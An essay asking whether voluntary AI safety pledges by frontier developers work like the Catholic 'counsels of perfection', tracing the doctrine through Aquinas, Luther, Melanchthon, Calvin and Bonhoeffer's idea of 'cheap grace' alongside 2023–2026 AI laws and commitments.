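# Voluntary AI safety commitments and the Catholic doctrine of counsels: can developers claim high standards without being bound?

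## Commands, counsels and the two layers of AI safety rules

Catholic moral teaching divides what Jesus asked of his followers into commandments, which bind every Christian, and counsels, which describe a better way of life that a Christian may decline without sin. The main text behind this division is Matthew 19:16-22. In the Douay-Rheims translation, a young man asks Jesus what good he must do to have everlasting life, and Jesus tells him to keep the commandments. When the man asks which ones, Jesus names six: the bans on murder, adultery, theft and false witness, and the duties to honour one's parents and to love one's neighbour as oneself.

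The young man replies that he has kept all of these since his youth and asks what he still lacks. This time Jesus begins his answer with a condition: "If thou wilt be perfect, go sell what thou hast". He tells the young man to give the money to the poor, and then to come and follow him. YouVersion's *St Matthew 19:16-22* ends with the young man going away sad, because "he had great possessions".

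Catholic readers take the "if" in "If you would be perfect" to mean that Jesus's first answer, to keep the commandments, was already complete. The young man had done what eternal life requires, and Jesus then offered him something higher. By walking away, he passed up the better course but broke no commandment. Other Christians have read the same words as an order, which he disobeyed.

Companies that train the most capable AI models are also subject to both laws and the promises and policies they have chosen to adopt. This resemblance suggests that a company might take credit for its high voluntary standard while being bound only by the lower legal one. Nobody seems to have argued this at length in print, and the comparison may be a poor one. Testing it requires some terms from both Catholic doctrine and AI policy.

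### Precepts, counsels and supererogation

A precept is a command that binds everyone to whom it applies. A counsel, or "counsel of perfection", recommends a better course that a person may decline without sin. *Evangelical Counsels*, Arthur Barnes's 1908 article in the Catholic Encyclopedia, describes the difference as one between necessity and free choice. Barnes writes that the precepts are in practice the Ten Commandments, as the New Testament interprets them, and that the counsels are for people who want to do "more than the minimum". He also cites conditional wording in Matthew 19, where Jesus says of people who give up marriage for the kingdom of heaven, "He that can receive it, let him receive it".

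The three main counsels are traditionally poverty, chastity and obedience. Following any of them means giving up something that is lawful to have. Barnes states that someone can be rich, married and held in honour, keep the commandments, and still enter heaven, but that the counsels are a surer and quicker way there. Thomas Aquinas had made the same distinction in the thirteenth century, writing in *Whether certain definite counsels are fittingly proposed in the New Law* (CCEL) that a commandment carries an obligation, while a counsel leaves the hearer to choose.

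Supererogation means doing something good that goes beyond what duty requires. The word comes from a Latin verb for paying out more than one owes, and moral philosophers now use it without reference to religion. It overlaps with "counsel", but a counsel is a piece of advice, while supererogation describes an act. Wiktionary's entry *counsel of perfection* quotes a 1988 history of moral reasoning, according to which the Jesuit theologian Lessius held that a person may kill in defence of his honour, but that it is a counsel of perfection to let oneself be killed instead. Lessius allowed both courses but ranked the second higher, so a person who takes it does more than duty requires.

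In ordinary English, "counsel of perfection" has drifted from its religious meaning. Babel Free's *Meaning of counsel of perfection* lists that meaning and a broader one, "Noble but impractical idealistic advice". Wiktionary gives a 2008 example of the broader use, in which two social scientists apply the phrase to guidelines for the ideal research proposal. In this sense, it is a polite way to dismiss a standard as too high for anyone to follow. The Catholic sense does not imply that the standard is impossible, since monks and nuns undertake to live by the counsels. Only the Catholic sense matters for the comparison with AI, because a safety pledge that no company could keep would be a different problem from one that companies could keep but may decline.

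### Law and voluntary pledges in December 2026

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The rules on how they should handle severe risks fall into two layers: a binding layer of law, and a voluntary layer of voluntary commitments and safety frameworks. A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law required the company to make. A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models.

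The two layers deal with much the same matters. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine texts up to June 2026, including state bills, a European code of practice and a set of company pledges. Four measures appear in all nine: writing a safety framework, assessing a model's risks, taking steps to reduce them, and publishing the framework, with redactions if necessary.

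The two layers also overlap. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a document that began as voluntary can become legally binding. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as the state trusting companies to design their own risk practices while giving public bodies the power to check them.

These are the main items of binding law, by date of enactment:

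- June 2024: The European Union enacted its AI Act. The Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. An amendment of July 2026 moved the deadlines for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) gives 1 January 2026 as the date it came into force.
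- December 2025: New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The signing was on 19 December according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, and on 16 December according to KPMG. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- 6 July 2026: Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) lists its two main demands on large AI companies as risk frameworks and yearly independent audits. This law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and by KPMG's account the audits start a year later.

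Of the three state laws, only California's is in force as of December 2026. All three put their main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. KPMG judged in August that only a few companies might currently meet that test. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) covers the same three states. Congress has passed no federal equivalent. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws, and KPMG could not yet tell whether it would lead to a challenge to any of the three laws.

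The voluntary layer is older. Its main items are:

- 2023: AI companies made eight promises to the US government, under the heading of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. They included testing models for dangerous abilities before major releases, protecting unreleased models from theft, and reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a safety framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. On a web page that it updated on 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still calls the policy "a voluntary framework". OpenAI and Google have frameworks of their own.
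- May 2024: Leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. CSIS counts 20 signatories.
- June 2026: A US executive order set up a scheme under which companies may give the federal government access to their models before release. CSIS stresses that the scheme is only voluntary. Around the same time a federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI.
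- 9 November 2026: Six governments and ten companies signed a declaration in Paris. The text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), presents the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the list in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, and more may still join.
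- November 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for AI legislation and listed voluntary actions that Anthropic, which he heads, had taken towards them.

### Whose phrase "cheap grace" is

The phrase "cheap grace" comes from Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German Lutheran pastor and theologian, and means forgiveness that people claim without repentance or obedience. People sometimes mistakenly credit it to Martin Luther, who lived four hundred years earlier. Bonhoeffer opened his book *Discipleship*, first published in 1937, with the phrase. *On Reading Bonhoeffer's Spiritual Classic, Discipleship* (2008) places the book in the struggle over the German churches under Hitler.

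The mix-up is understandable, because Luther did reject the division between precepts and counsels, and Bonhoeffer's complaint resembles his. But Luther was writing against Catholics, while Bonhoeffer was writing primarily about his fellow Lutherans and called his target an enemy of "our Church". Conciliar Post (2020) interprets his opening chapter as an attack on Protestant, especially Lutheran, habits of mind, such as reducing faith to agreement with a creed.

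The Lutheran churches had rejected the two-level scheme of commands and counsels centuries before 1937, yet Bonhoeffer still found cheap grace in them. He held the older Catholic arrangement partly responsible for the church's low standards, but his own church was evidence that a community can excuse itself from high standards without an official list of optional ones. Making voluntary AI commitments legally binding may therefore not be enough to cure a similar fault in AI.

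### Three questions in one

Asking whether voluntary AI safety pledges work like counsels runs together three questions, and the answers could differ.

AI safety rules may not have the same structure as Catholic precepts and counsels. In the Catholic scheme, the precepts are complete in themselves, and the counsels are added to them. AI safety rules developed in roughly the reverse order, with voluntary commitments coming before regulation. The companies that made the 2023 White House commitments intended them to last until regulations covered "substantially the same issues", so those commitments look more like stand-ins for missing precepts than advice to people who already have a full set. A developer also writes its own safety framework, whereas the young man in the Gospel received his counsel from Jesus. Finally, Catholic teaching allows a person to make a counsel binding by a vow to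 God, from which he cannot simply release himself. Much depends on whether a company's pledge has anything comparable.

Four charges against the old division can be drawn from Luther and Bonhoeffer: it relabels a duty as optional, it lets the bound party release itself, professing the higher standard brings undeserved standing, and the higher standard excuses the lower one. Even if AI pledges match the old division perfectly in structure, whether they have had any of these effects depends on what companies promised, what they did, what they later rewrote and what credit they received. Voluntary standards might even raise the legal minimum by giving legislators something to copy. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does, while the heavier proposals failed. That finding equally supports the hopeful reading that voluntary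 practice became law and the gloomier one that the law settled at a level the companies had chosen for themselves.

The last question is whether safety can be optional at all, which no record of good or bad behaviour can settle. The young man who kept his possessions bore the spiritual loss himself, but when a developer skips a precaution against a severe risk, much of the danger falls on people who had no say in the decision. If the company owes those people the precaution, then it was never a counsel, even if the company called it one and followed it faithfully. A defender of voluntary pledges can reply that companies are obliged to take only reasonable care and can choose to do more, much as a doctor can work unpaid nights at a clinic without other doctors being at fault for going home. The disagreement is then about what level of care is required and who gets to set it.

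## How counsels work in Catholic teaching: free to take up, binding once vowed

Catholic theologians mostly take their account of the counsels from Thomas Aquinas, the Dominican friar who wrote the *Summa Theologiae*, a theology textbook, between about 1265 and 1273. He held that either circumstances or a vow can turn an optional act into a duty.

### What the commandments require and what the counsels add

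Aquinas starts from the goal of human life, which he takes to be eternal happiness with God. In the text published by CCEL, he argues that the counsels make reaching this goal surer and quicker. People stand between worldly and spiritual goods, and the more they cling to one kind, the further they move from the other. The commandments are meant to prevent people from making wealth or pleasure the whole purpose of their lives and so losing the spiritual goods altogether. Merely using worldly goods does not cut a person off from spiritual ones, but it can slow his progress toward eternal happiness, and the counsels address this problem.

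A person who follows the three counsels gives up one kind of worldly good under each. Poverty means giving up riches, chastity means giving up sexual pleasure, even within marriage, and obedience means giving up honours and the pride that goes with them. Aquinas, in *Texts of Aquinas on the Counsels*, also explains the counsels by the worries they remove, which are about possessions, family and what to do with oneself. A monk is free of these worries because he owns nothing, has no wife or children, and lets a superior direct his actions.

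Few Christians give up all three for life, but anyone can follow a counsel on a single occasion. Aquinas's examples include giving alms to a poor man when one does not owe them, abstaining from sex for a time in order to pray, and forgiving an injury for which one could justly seek redress. A person who does any of these commits himself to nothing afterwards.

The condition that one does not owe the alms matters because Aquinas thought that people do owe some alms. In an early commentary, he sorts a person's goods by how much the person needs them. A person should normally keep what he and his dependants need to stay alive. He also needs enough to live in a way that suits his position in society, but there is no exact figure for this, since he could have somewhat more or less and still live suitably. Giving from within that margin is a counsel, but precept requires him to give away anything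 beyond it. A rich merchant who gives part of his surplus to the poor is therefore only paying what he owes, however generous he looks. Aquinas says that no general rule can fix where the surplus begins, and he leaves the question to good judgment. The merchant is the first to judge, so he has some room to draw the line in his own favour.

Aquinas treats love of enemies in a similar way. Every Christian must be ready to help an enemy in need, and must do so when the need arises. Doing good to an enemy who has no special need is a counsel. Mortimer points out in *Counsels of Perfection and Reformation Political Thought* that Aquinas also read Jesus's words about turning the other cheek as a precept to be always ready not to resist, though the common good may sometimes require a person to fight. In both cases, whether an act is obligatory depends on the circumstances, and a person cannot make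 a duty optional by calling it a counsel.

### Perfection is commanded of everyone

Aquinas argues in New Advent's *Question 184. The state of perfection in general* that perfection consists essentially in charity, meaning love of God and neighbour, which God commands of everyone. Jesus's words to the rich young man might suggest that perfection belongs to the counsels and that ordinary Christians need not aim at it, but Aquinas rejects this reading. The commandment is to love God with one's whole heart, so it has no upper limit beyond which further love would be optional. Aquinas compares this to a doctor, who limits how much of a drug he gives but not how much health he aims for.

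In this comparison, the counsels are the drug. Most of the commandments forbid things that are incompatible with charity, such as adultery. The counsels remove things that are compatible with charity but can get in its way, such as marriage and business. Poverty is therefore useful only so far as it helps a person to love. Aquinas also notes that Jesus told the young man to sell his goods and then added "follow Me". Selling them was the way to perfection, which consisted in following Jesus.

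Aquinas himself raises the objection that if God commands perfection, everyone who is less than perfect seems to be breaking a commandment. He answers that people can keep this commandment to different degrees. The lowest degree is to love nothing above God, as much as God, or contrary to God. Anyone who falls below this degree breaks the commandment, but reaching it is enough to keep it. The highest degree is out of reach in this life, so nobody sins by missing it.

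The answer works, but it brings back a minimum. Everyone should aim for the highest standard, yet only falling below the minimum counts as a breach, and a critic could say that such an aim demands nothing. Aquinas offers a partial safeguard in New Advent's *Question 186. Things in which the religious state properly consists*. All Christians must do the good that their circumstances require of them. Someone who does no more than that out of weakness does not sin, but someone who scorns the idea of going further does. Outsiders can rarely prove contempt, however, so the safeguard may do little to restrain a dishonest person, even if it troubles an honest person's conscience.

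Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas held ordinary people to a lower ideal. David Heyd reads him as saying that the higher standard is really a duty, from which most people are excused by their weakness. Rooney, in *Vocation to Love*, disagrees. He argues that the church needs some people to live by the counsels, much as a town needs some people to farm and others to build, but that this need does not oblige any particular person to do so. He cites the strong example of Abraham, whom Aquinas considered perfect even though he was rich and married. Aquinas also warned, however, that weaker people should not presume that they can be perfect while rich and married, just as an unarmed man should not attack his enemies because Samson once killed many with a jawbone.

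The freedom to decline a counsel also has an exception. Aquinas believed that the Holy Spirit moves certain people to enter religious life, and that anyone who feels this should act at once, without waiting for advice. Rooney concludes that such a person would be to blame for holding back, so a counsel that is optional for Christians in general can be a duty for one of them.

### Being in a "state of perfection"

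In Aquinas's terms, a person enters the "state of perfection" by binding himself permanently, in a solemn ceremony, to things that lead to perfection. The term does not mean that he is perfect. Monks, nuns and friars, whom Catholics call "religious" (as a noun), bind themselves this way. Bishops are also in the state, because they commit themselves for life to the people in their care. Parish priests are not, since they can give up their parishes.

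In the New Advent translation, Aquinas says that "wicked bishops or religious" are in the state of perfection although they have no charity, while other people have full charity and never enter that state. He illustrates the difference with Jesus's parable of two sons whose father asks them to work in his vineyard. One son refuses but later goes, while the other agrees but does not go.

Aquinas argues that a monk who lacks holiness is not a liar for living as a monk, because he professes only to be aiming at perfection. Similarly, a student who enrols at a school claims to be studying, not to be learned already. The monk becomes a deceiver only if he gives up the aim. Strictly understood, then, entering religious life entitles nobody to credit for having reached perfection. The public may not have understood it so strictly. Mortimer observes that by tying the counsels to religious vows, Aquinas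 did suggest that the highest standards of Christian life were for monks and nuns and not for ordinary Christians.

### What a vow changes

A vow is a promise to God. According to Aquinas, in New Advent's *Question 88. Vows*, it requires deliberation, a decision and then a promise. A man who only plans to fast next month has not made a vow and can change his mind. He can make a vow silently, because God knows his thoughts, but people often speak their vows aloud so that respect for the witnesses will help them keep their word. Because vows are made only to God, a monk who promises to obey his abbot vows to God that he will keep that promise.

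A person cannot vow to do something sinful or pointless, and he cannot bind himself in a matter that someone else controls. A vow properly concerns a "better good", something beyond what salvation requires, which is why vows and counsels go together. Once a man has vowed to follow a counsel, it becomes a precept for him, though it remains a counsel for everyone else.

A vow binds because people have a duty to keep faith. Aquinas thinks honesty also requires people to keep their promises to one another, even those not enforceable in civil law. In his view, a promise to another person benefits that person, who may need the assurance. God needs neither the service nor the assurance, so a vow benefits the person who makes it, by fixing his will on something good that he might otherwise abandon. Company safety pledges are promises to other people, who may rely on them.

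Aquinas compares vows to laws to explain why a vow may later be lifted or changed. Legislators write a law to suit most cases, and occasionally someone has to decide that it should not apply to an unusual one. A person who makes a vow in effect makes a law for himself, and he cannot foresee everything either. If the vow turns out to be harmful or useless, or stands in the way of a greater good, a church authority can release him from it (a dispensation) or replace it with another obligation (a commutation).

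Aquinas holds that a person cannot release himself from a vow. The recipient of a promise decides whether to accept what is offered. God is the recipient of a vow, and a prelate, meaning a bishop or another senior churchman, acts in God's place. The person who made the vow may not follow his own judgment, "because he does not stand in the place of God". Aquinas allows exceptions only when the person cannot consult a prelate and either has vowed something clearly unlawful or is being seriously harmed by a vow of fasting or the like.

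A prelate cannot dispense from vows at will. Some theologians had held that he could, as a master can overrule a servant, but Aquinas replies, in the text on New Advent, that a prelate is a steward and not an owner. If he releases someone from a vow for no apparent reason, the release does not excuse that person from sin. If there is real doubt about whether the vow should stand, the person can safely rely on the prelate's decision. A valid dispensation therefore needs both a reason and a decision by someone other than the person who made the vow.

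For the most solemn vows, Aquinas went further and held that not even the pope could release a monk from chastity. He was arguing against Pope Innocent IV and others, who thought the pope could do this for the common good, for instance if the monk's marriage would bring peace to a country. The church has since become more lenient. Under the 1983 Code of Canon Law, a monk or nun who receives permission to leave religious life is also released from the vows, but the permission must still come from a church authority.

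### Poverty before and after a vow

Suppose a merchant owns a house and has some savings. He must not steal or make money the purpose of his life, and he owes his surplus to the poor, but he may keep the rest. If he gives away half his savings, he follows the counsel of poverty in that act but is not bound to do so again. Since he has made no promise, he could live simply for ten years and then buy a larger house without breaking one.

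Now suppose that he joins a religious order and vows poverty. Poverty is no better in itself than it was the day before, but he has given up the right to own things. According to Aquinas, the vow adds something to ten years of simple living because a man lives his life one moment at a time, so he cannot hand it all over at once and can give his future only by promising it.

From this point on, keeping property for himself is a mortal sin, which in Catholic teaching means a sin grave enough to cut a person off from God. If he steals, he breaks his vow as well as the commandment. The order's smaller rules bind him less strictly. According to New Advent, a monk who breaks one sins mortally only if he acts out of contempt or against a direct order. Among the Dominicans, Aquinas's order, breaking such a rule brought a punishment but was not in itself a sin.

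Aquinas thinks that a monk's sin can be worse than the same sin in a layman if it breaks his vow, shows contempt, or causes scandal, since many people notice how he lives. But he also thinks that a monk who sins out of weakness, without breaking his vow or causing scandal, sins less gravely than a layman would, because the monk's many good works outweigh a small fault and his companions help him recover from a serious one. Critics of the counsels could cite this to support their complaint that professing a higher standard earns a person leniency, although Aquinas limits this leniency to sins that leave the vow intact.

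If the former merchant comes to think his vow was a mistake, he has to ask to be released from it and give a reason. He cannot end it by announcing that circumstances have changed. Aquinas had little respect for monks who avoided this kind of oversight. He quotes an early monastic text on the Sarabaites, who supported themselves, had no superior and did as they pleased. The text calls them "the worst class of monks", even though it says they worked harder than the monks in monasteries.

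### Merit and the treasury of merits

In Catholic teaching, merit is a good work's claim to a reward from God, and it depends on God's grace and his promise to reward such works. According to Barnes's article in the Catholic Encyclopedia, giving up something lawful earns merit only when a person does it for the sake of Christ and to be freer to serve him. Aquinas adds that a smaller deed done with greater love can earn more merit than a larger one. A sacrifice that looks generous may therefore earn very little merit, and observers cannot tell how much it earns.

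Aquinas also argues that a good deed is better done with a vow than without one, even though a person who has made no vow is free to leave it undone. A vow makes the deed an act of worship and fixes the will on the good. It also gives God more, as giving a tree with its fruit gives more than giving the fruit alone, because the person hands over the freedom to stop along with the deed. Aquinas counts that freedom among the most valuable things a person has. On this view, someone who adopts a voluntary standard deserves more credit once they can no longer drop it.

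Later medieval teaching allowed merit to be shared. In 1343 Pope Clement VI declared that the merits of Christ, together with those of Mary and the saints, formed a treasury that the church could draw on for the benefit of others. The church did so by granting indulgences. An indulgence reduces the punishment still due for a sin after God has forgiven it. That punishment is served either in this life or in purgatory, where souls are purified before entering heaven.

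The counsels and the treasury of merit both assume that a person can do more than God requires. Theologians held that some saints had done more penance than their own sins required, and that the excess could help people who had done less. Protestants later rejected that assumption and the rest of the scheme. Catholic theologians had always placed Christ's merits at the centre of the treasury, and they expected people seeking an indulgence to repent. Even so, the scheme let an ordinary Christian benefit from a higher standard that someone else had kept.

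### The case of Matthew Grabow

In the 1410s a Dominican friar, Matthew Grabow of Wismar, tried to reserve the counsels for the religious orders. His targets included the Brothers and Sisters of the Common Life, a movement in the Netherlands whose members shared their goods and lived chastely together but took no permanent vows. They were in effect following the counsels without the usual legal status. DBNL's *The Modern Devotion*, a history of the movement, describes their opponents' accusation that they were getting around church law by founding what was in practice a new religious order, which was forbidden.

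According to Mortimer, Grabow denied that lay people could fulfil the counsels at all and argued that it was a sin for them even to try to live without property. His complaint went from the bishop's court at Utrecht to the Council of Constance, a church assembly that met from 1414 to 1418. The council's judge in the case asked Jean Gerson, chancellor of the University of Paris and a leading theologian, for his opinion.

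Gerson dated his answer 3 April 1418 and arranged it in six propositions. The first, in the Latin text held by the Badische Landesbibliothek, is that only the Christian religion is properly called "religion". He was objecting to the common use of "religion" to mean life in a religious order, as if monks and friars had more of it than other Christians. Gerson replied that there was one religion for everyone, and that people who married or owned property could still live the perfect Christian life. The judges condemned Grabow in May 1419 and ordered his tract burned.

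Mortimer takes the verdict as clarifying the church's position on the counsels, but Raley (2023), in *Friar Matthew Grabow and the Devotio moderna at the Council of Constance*, gives reasons for caution. He finds the outcome had "surprisingly little to do" with the Brothers and Sisters. Grabow's arguments also threatened the right of university teachers outside the religious orders to take part in the council's decisions, and so threatened the council's own authority, which Gerson and his allies were determined to protect.

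Later events support Raley. Two years after the verdict, Pope Martin V ordered an investigation of small communities that lived like religious orders without an approved rule. The investigators found no fault with them. Later popes granted the houses privileges, but in return their members had to take vows, adopt the Rule of St Augustine and eventually withdraw into cloisters. The church had rejected Grabow's claim that lay people could not live by the counsels, but it remained uneasy about people who did so without binding themselves.

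### Modern Catholic teaching

The Second Vatican Council gave Gerson's point far greater prominence. In *Lumen gentium*, its 1964 constitution on the church, the bishops taught that God calls all the faithful, whatever their rank or way of life, to the fullness of Christian life and the perfection of charity, a teaching known as the universal call to holiness. They said the faithful are obliged, as well as invited, to strive for holiness. The council also kept the vows and the special place of religious life, so the distinction between precepts and counsels survived.

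USCCB's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the US bishops' edition of the church's official summary of its teaching, follows Aquinas closely in paragraphs 1973 and 1974, citing his article on perfection and treating the counsels as means to charity. It says that each person should practise them according to his or her vocation, and describes charity as "never satisfied with not giving more". A Catholic who stops at the commandments, reasoning that everything further is optional, is therefore misusing the church's doctrine.

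## What Luther and Bonhoeffer objected to

Martin Luther objected to the doctrine of counsels itself, not only to its misuse. In the early 1520s Luther, a friar who had vowed poverty, chastity and obedience, argued that God asks the same of every Christian. He was mainly concerned with what the doctrine did to Christ's commands. Four centuries later, Bonhoeffer accepted Luther's conclusion and asked why the churches that had adopted it expected so little of their members. His main concern was how people use the promise of forgiveness to excuse themselves.

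### Luther's case against monastic vows

Luther wrote *The Judgment of Martin Luther on Monastic Vows* in 1521 and published it in 1522. Sojka (2016), in *Dietrich Bonhoeffer's "Costly Grace" as a Reminder of Reformation Theology*, lists Luther's five charges: that monastic vows have no basis in the word of God, and that they conflict with faith, Christian freedom, God's commandments and common sense.

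Under the first charge, Luther held that the so-called counsels bind all Christians, just as the commandments do. He also reinterpreted the three main counsels, taking obedience to mean humility, poverty to mean a readiness to lend one's possessions to a neighbour in need, and chastity to mean keeping the body holy. On this reading, a married shopkeeper can and must keep all three. A Catholic could answer that Luther made the counsels universal partly by making them easier, since the shopkeeper can now practise poverty without selling his shop.

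Luther's other main complaint was about merit. Monks believed that their vows earned them credit with God, whereas Luther taught that God forgives people through faith alone. He concluded that a vow made to earn merit is worth nothing to God and that the monk should break it. But according to Sojka, Luther thought a Christian was still free to live in a monastery, train his body, meditate on scripture and serve his neighbours, provided he regarded this life as no holier than any other calling.

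This changed who could release a monk from his vows. Aquinas had required a dispensation, but Luther told monks that a vow based on a false belief was already void, so they didn't need anyone's permission to leave. He later left his own order and married a former nun. To Catholics, this looked like excusing himself from a promise to God. Luther answered that no valid promise had existed, but he was judging his own case, which is a problem for anyone who cites him against people releasing themselves from their commitments.

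### "Do not resist evil"

Luther made a broader attack in *Temporal Authority* (1523), also known in English as *On Secular Authority*. He dedicated it to Duke John of Saxony, who was troubled by the Sermon on the Mount, where Jesus tells his listeners not to resist evil and to let a man who takes their coat have their cloak as well. The duke had to punish thieves and fight wars, and he wanted to know how a ruler could do this and remain a Christian.

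According to Luther, the university theologians, whom he called "sophists", taught that Jesus was only advising people who wished to be perfect. His words therefore did not bind a prince, who could use the sword with a clear conscience. Luther replied that this teaching had no basis in scripture. In the same sermon, Jesus refuses to let anyone set aside the least part of his teaching, and Luther took him to condemn those who do not love their enemies. Luther wrote that the theologians had changed a command into a counsel because it embarrassed powerful people, and they wanted the princes to "come off with honor".

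Luther also objected to sorting Christians into a perfect class, given counsels to follow, and an imperfect class, given only the commandments. He placed perfection in the heart and held that the most perfect Christian is whoever believes and loves the most, whether prince or peasant, monk or layman.

Mortimer also finds in Luther's preface the complaint that the counsels had let the clergy exalt themselves. On this view, only the clergy could follow Christ's highest principles, so secular rulers, who punish and fight, belonged to a lower order of Christians and had to defer to the pope. Luther himself writes more about the favour done to the princes, but one of his remarks supports her reading. He says the theologians described the sword as belonging to an imperfect way of life, yet granted it to bishops and above all to the pope, whose way of life they called the most perfect. By this account,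 the clergy claimed a higher standard than the princes while holding the power that standard seemed to rule out.

Luther answered the duke by saying that God governs the world in two ways. True Christians need no law, since they willingly do more than any law could demand, but they are rare. God therefore also set up rulers to restrain everyone else by force. Luther compares a ruler who relied on the gospel alone to a shepherd who puts wolves, lions and sheep in one fold and tells them to be peaceful, where the sheep would obey but soon be killed.

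Luther argued that a Christian should put up with wrongs done to himself but has no right to give up what belongs to his neighbour. When someone wrongs his neighbour, love may require him to use force, for instance as a judge or a soldier. The duke could therefore keep his sword, so long as he used it for his subjects and not for himself.

Luther thus still distinguished between duties that rulers enforce and duties that they cannot. He denied only that a Christian may decline the second kind. No court can punish a man for failing to love his enemies, but Luther held that he must love them anyway. He thought the theologians he attacked had mistaken unenforceable duties for optional ones.

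### Melanchthon and Calvin

Philip Melanchthon, Luther's closest colleague, took up the argument in a 1521 theology textbook. He complained that the teaching on counsels had spread the idea that nobody could run public affairs according to the gospel. In 1530 the Lutheran princes presented the emperor with their statement of faith, the Augsburg Confession, whose article 27 dealt with monastic vows. Catholic theologians wrote a rebuttal, and Melanchthon replied in the *Apology of the Augsburg Confession*. The Apology's article on vows appears in the Book of Concord as *Article XXVII. Of Monastic Vows*.

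Melanchthon's main argument is against supererogation, the idea that a person can do more than God requires. God commands people to love him with their whole heart, and no saint has ever fully done so. Since no one does all that God requires, no one can do more, and monks cannot have surplus merits to pass on to others. Aquinas also held that the command to love God has no limit, but he counted the lowest degree of that love as enough to fulfill it. Melanchthon held that anyone who does not love God with their whole heart is guilty and needs forgiveness.

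The Catholic side distinguished, as Aquinas had, between being in a state of perfection and being perfect. Melanchthon called this "prettily phrased". If that was all they meant, he argued, then a farmer or a craftsman was in the same state, since everyone ought to grow in faith and love. He retold a story about Anthony, the Egyptian hermit, who asked God how far he had progressed. God told him in a dream that a shoemaker in Alexandria was his equal. Anthony visited the man and learned only that he said a short prayer for the city each morning and then went to work.

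Melanchthon doubted that the monks' defenders believed their own modest claims, because the monks were still selling surplus merits to other people. Those sales made sense only if monks did more than God required.

Melanchthon also accused the monks of failing to live by their vows. They boasted of poverty while living in plenty, and of obedience although they had arranged to be exempt from the authority of bishops and princes. He was writing as an opponent, and he admitted that some monasteries had good men in them. He also wrote that people ought to keep lawful vows. This sounds stricter than Luther's view, but it doesn't settle who decides which vows are lawful.

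John Calvin, the French reformer who led the church in Geneva, interpreted the commandments so broadly that they left no room for counsels. He argued that when God forbids an evil, he also commands the opposite good. "Thou shalt not kill" therefore also requires people to do whatever they can to keep their neighbours alive. Calvin thought that few things had done more harm than letting Christians choose whether to love their enemies. By Mortimer's account, Calvin, at least in this part of his work, did not recognise any acts as praiseworthy but not obligatory.

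### The Catholic replies

Catholic theologians began answering Luther before he wrote either of his two books. In a 1518 defence of his Ninety-five Theses, he had remarked that many theologians were wrong to treat turning the other cheek as mere advice. The theologians of Louvain condemned his view in 1519. In 1521 the Paris theology faculty called it false and contrary to scripture properly understood, and said that it made the law of Christ "far too onerous".

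Mortimer explains that the Paris theologians saw the counsels as a way to make Christianity bearable by holding ordinary people to a standard they could meet. If every good act is a duty, people sin whenever they do less than the best they could. Luther accepted this consequence. He thought everyone does fall short, and that seeing this drives people to rely on God's grace.

Martyrdom gave the Catholics a stronger argument. Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish Dominican who taught at Salamanca from the 1520s, held that a person may kill an attacker to save his own life but does not have to. A martyr gives up that right for a spiritual good, so Vitoria could admire him without blaming a Christian who defends himself. This position is harder to hold for someone who believes that every good act is a duty, because if either choice is a duty, a Christian who makes the other does wrong.

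The Lutherans ran into this difficulty themselves. In 1518 Luther had written that Christians must not resist anyone, even when they disapprove of what is being done. In the 1530s, when the emperor looked likely to attack the Lutheran princes, their theologians needed a justification for fighting back and found one in the Roman law maxim that it is permitted to repel force with force. But a mere permission fitted badly with a theology in which every good act is obligatory, so Melanchthon turned self-defence into a duty of love. In 1550 the pastors of Magdeburg, a city under siege by imperial armies, wrote that magistrates must resist. Lutherans had gone from forbidding resistance to requiring it in about thirty years, which shows that they could abolish optional goods without settling which acts were good.

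A more basic reply is that Luther misdescribed his opponents. Mortimer finds that few of Luther's contemporaries saw the counsels as he claimed. When they spoke of counsels, they usually meant the three that monks vowed to follow. Leading theologians of the early sixteenth century followed Aquinas and classed turning the other cheek as a precept. The Paris faculty did deny that it was a precept, but only after Luther had accused his opponents of doing so. The faculty also did not use the counsels to defend the church's power over princes.

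Luther's charge is therefore shaky as history. He described something institutions can do but didn't prove that many theologians had done it. To prove it in a particular case, a critic has to show that the duty existed before someone called it optional.

### Bonhoeffer on how grace became cheap

Bonhoeffer worked out much of *Discipleship* in lectures to trainee pastors at Finkenwalde, an illegal seminary run by the Confessing Church, a Protestant movement that opposed Nazi control of the churches. In his first chapter, he describes cheap grace as what the church offers when it preaches forgiveness without asking for repentance, baptises people without holding them to any discipline, and absolves them without hearing their confession. Costly grace is the same forgiveness together with the call to follow Jesus, which may lead to a person's death.

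Bonhoeffer also calls cheap grace the "grace which we bestow on ourselves". Normally, one person admits a wrong and another, who has the right to forgive it, does so. Someone who relies on cheap grace does both himself. He reasons that God forgives sinners, that he is a sinner, and that God has therefore forgiven him, so his life can go on as before. Nobody has examined him or asked him to change.

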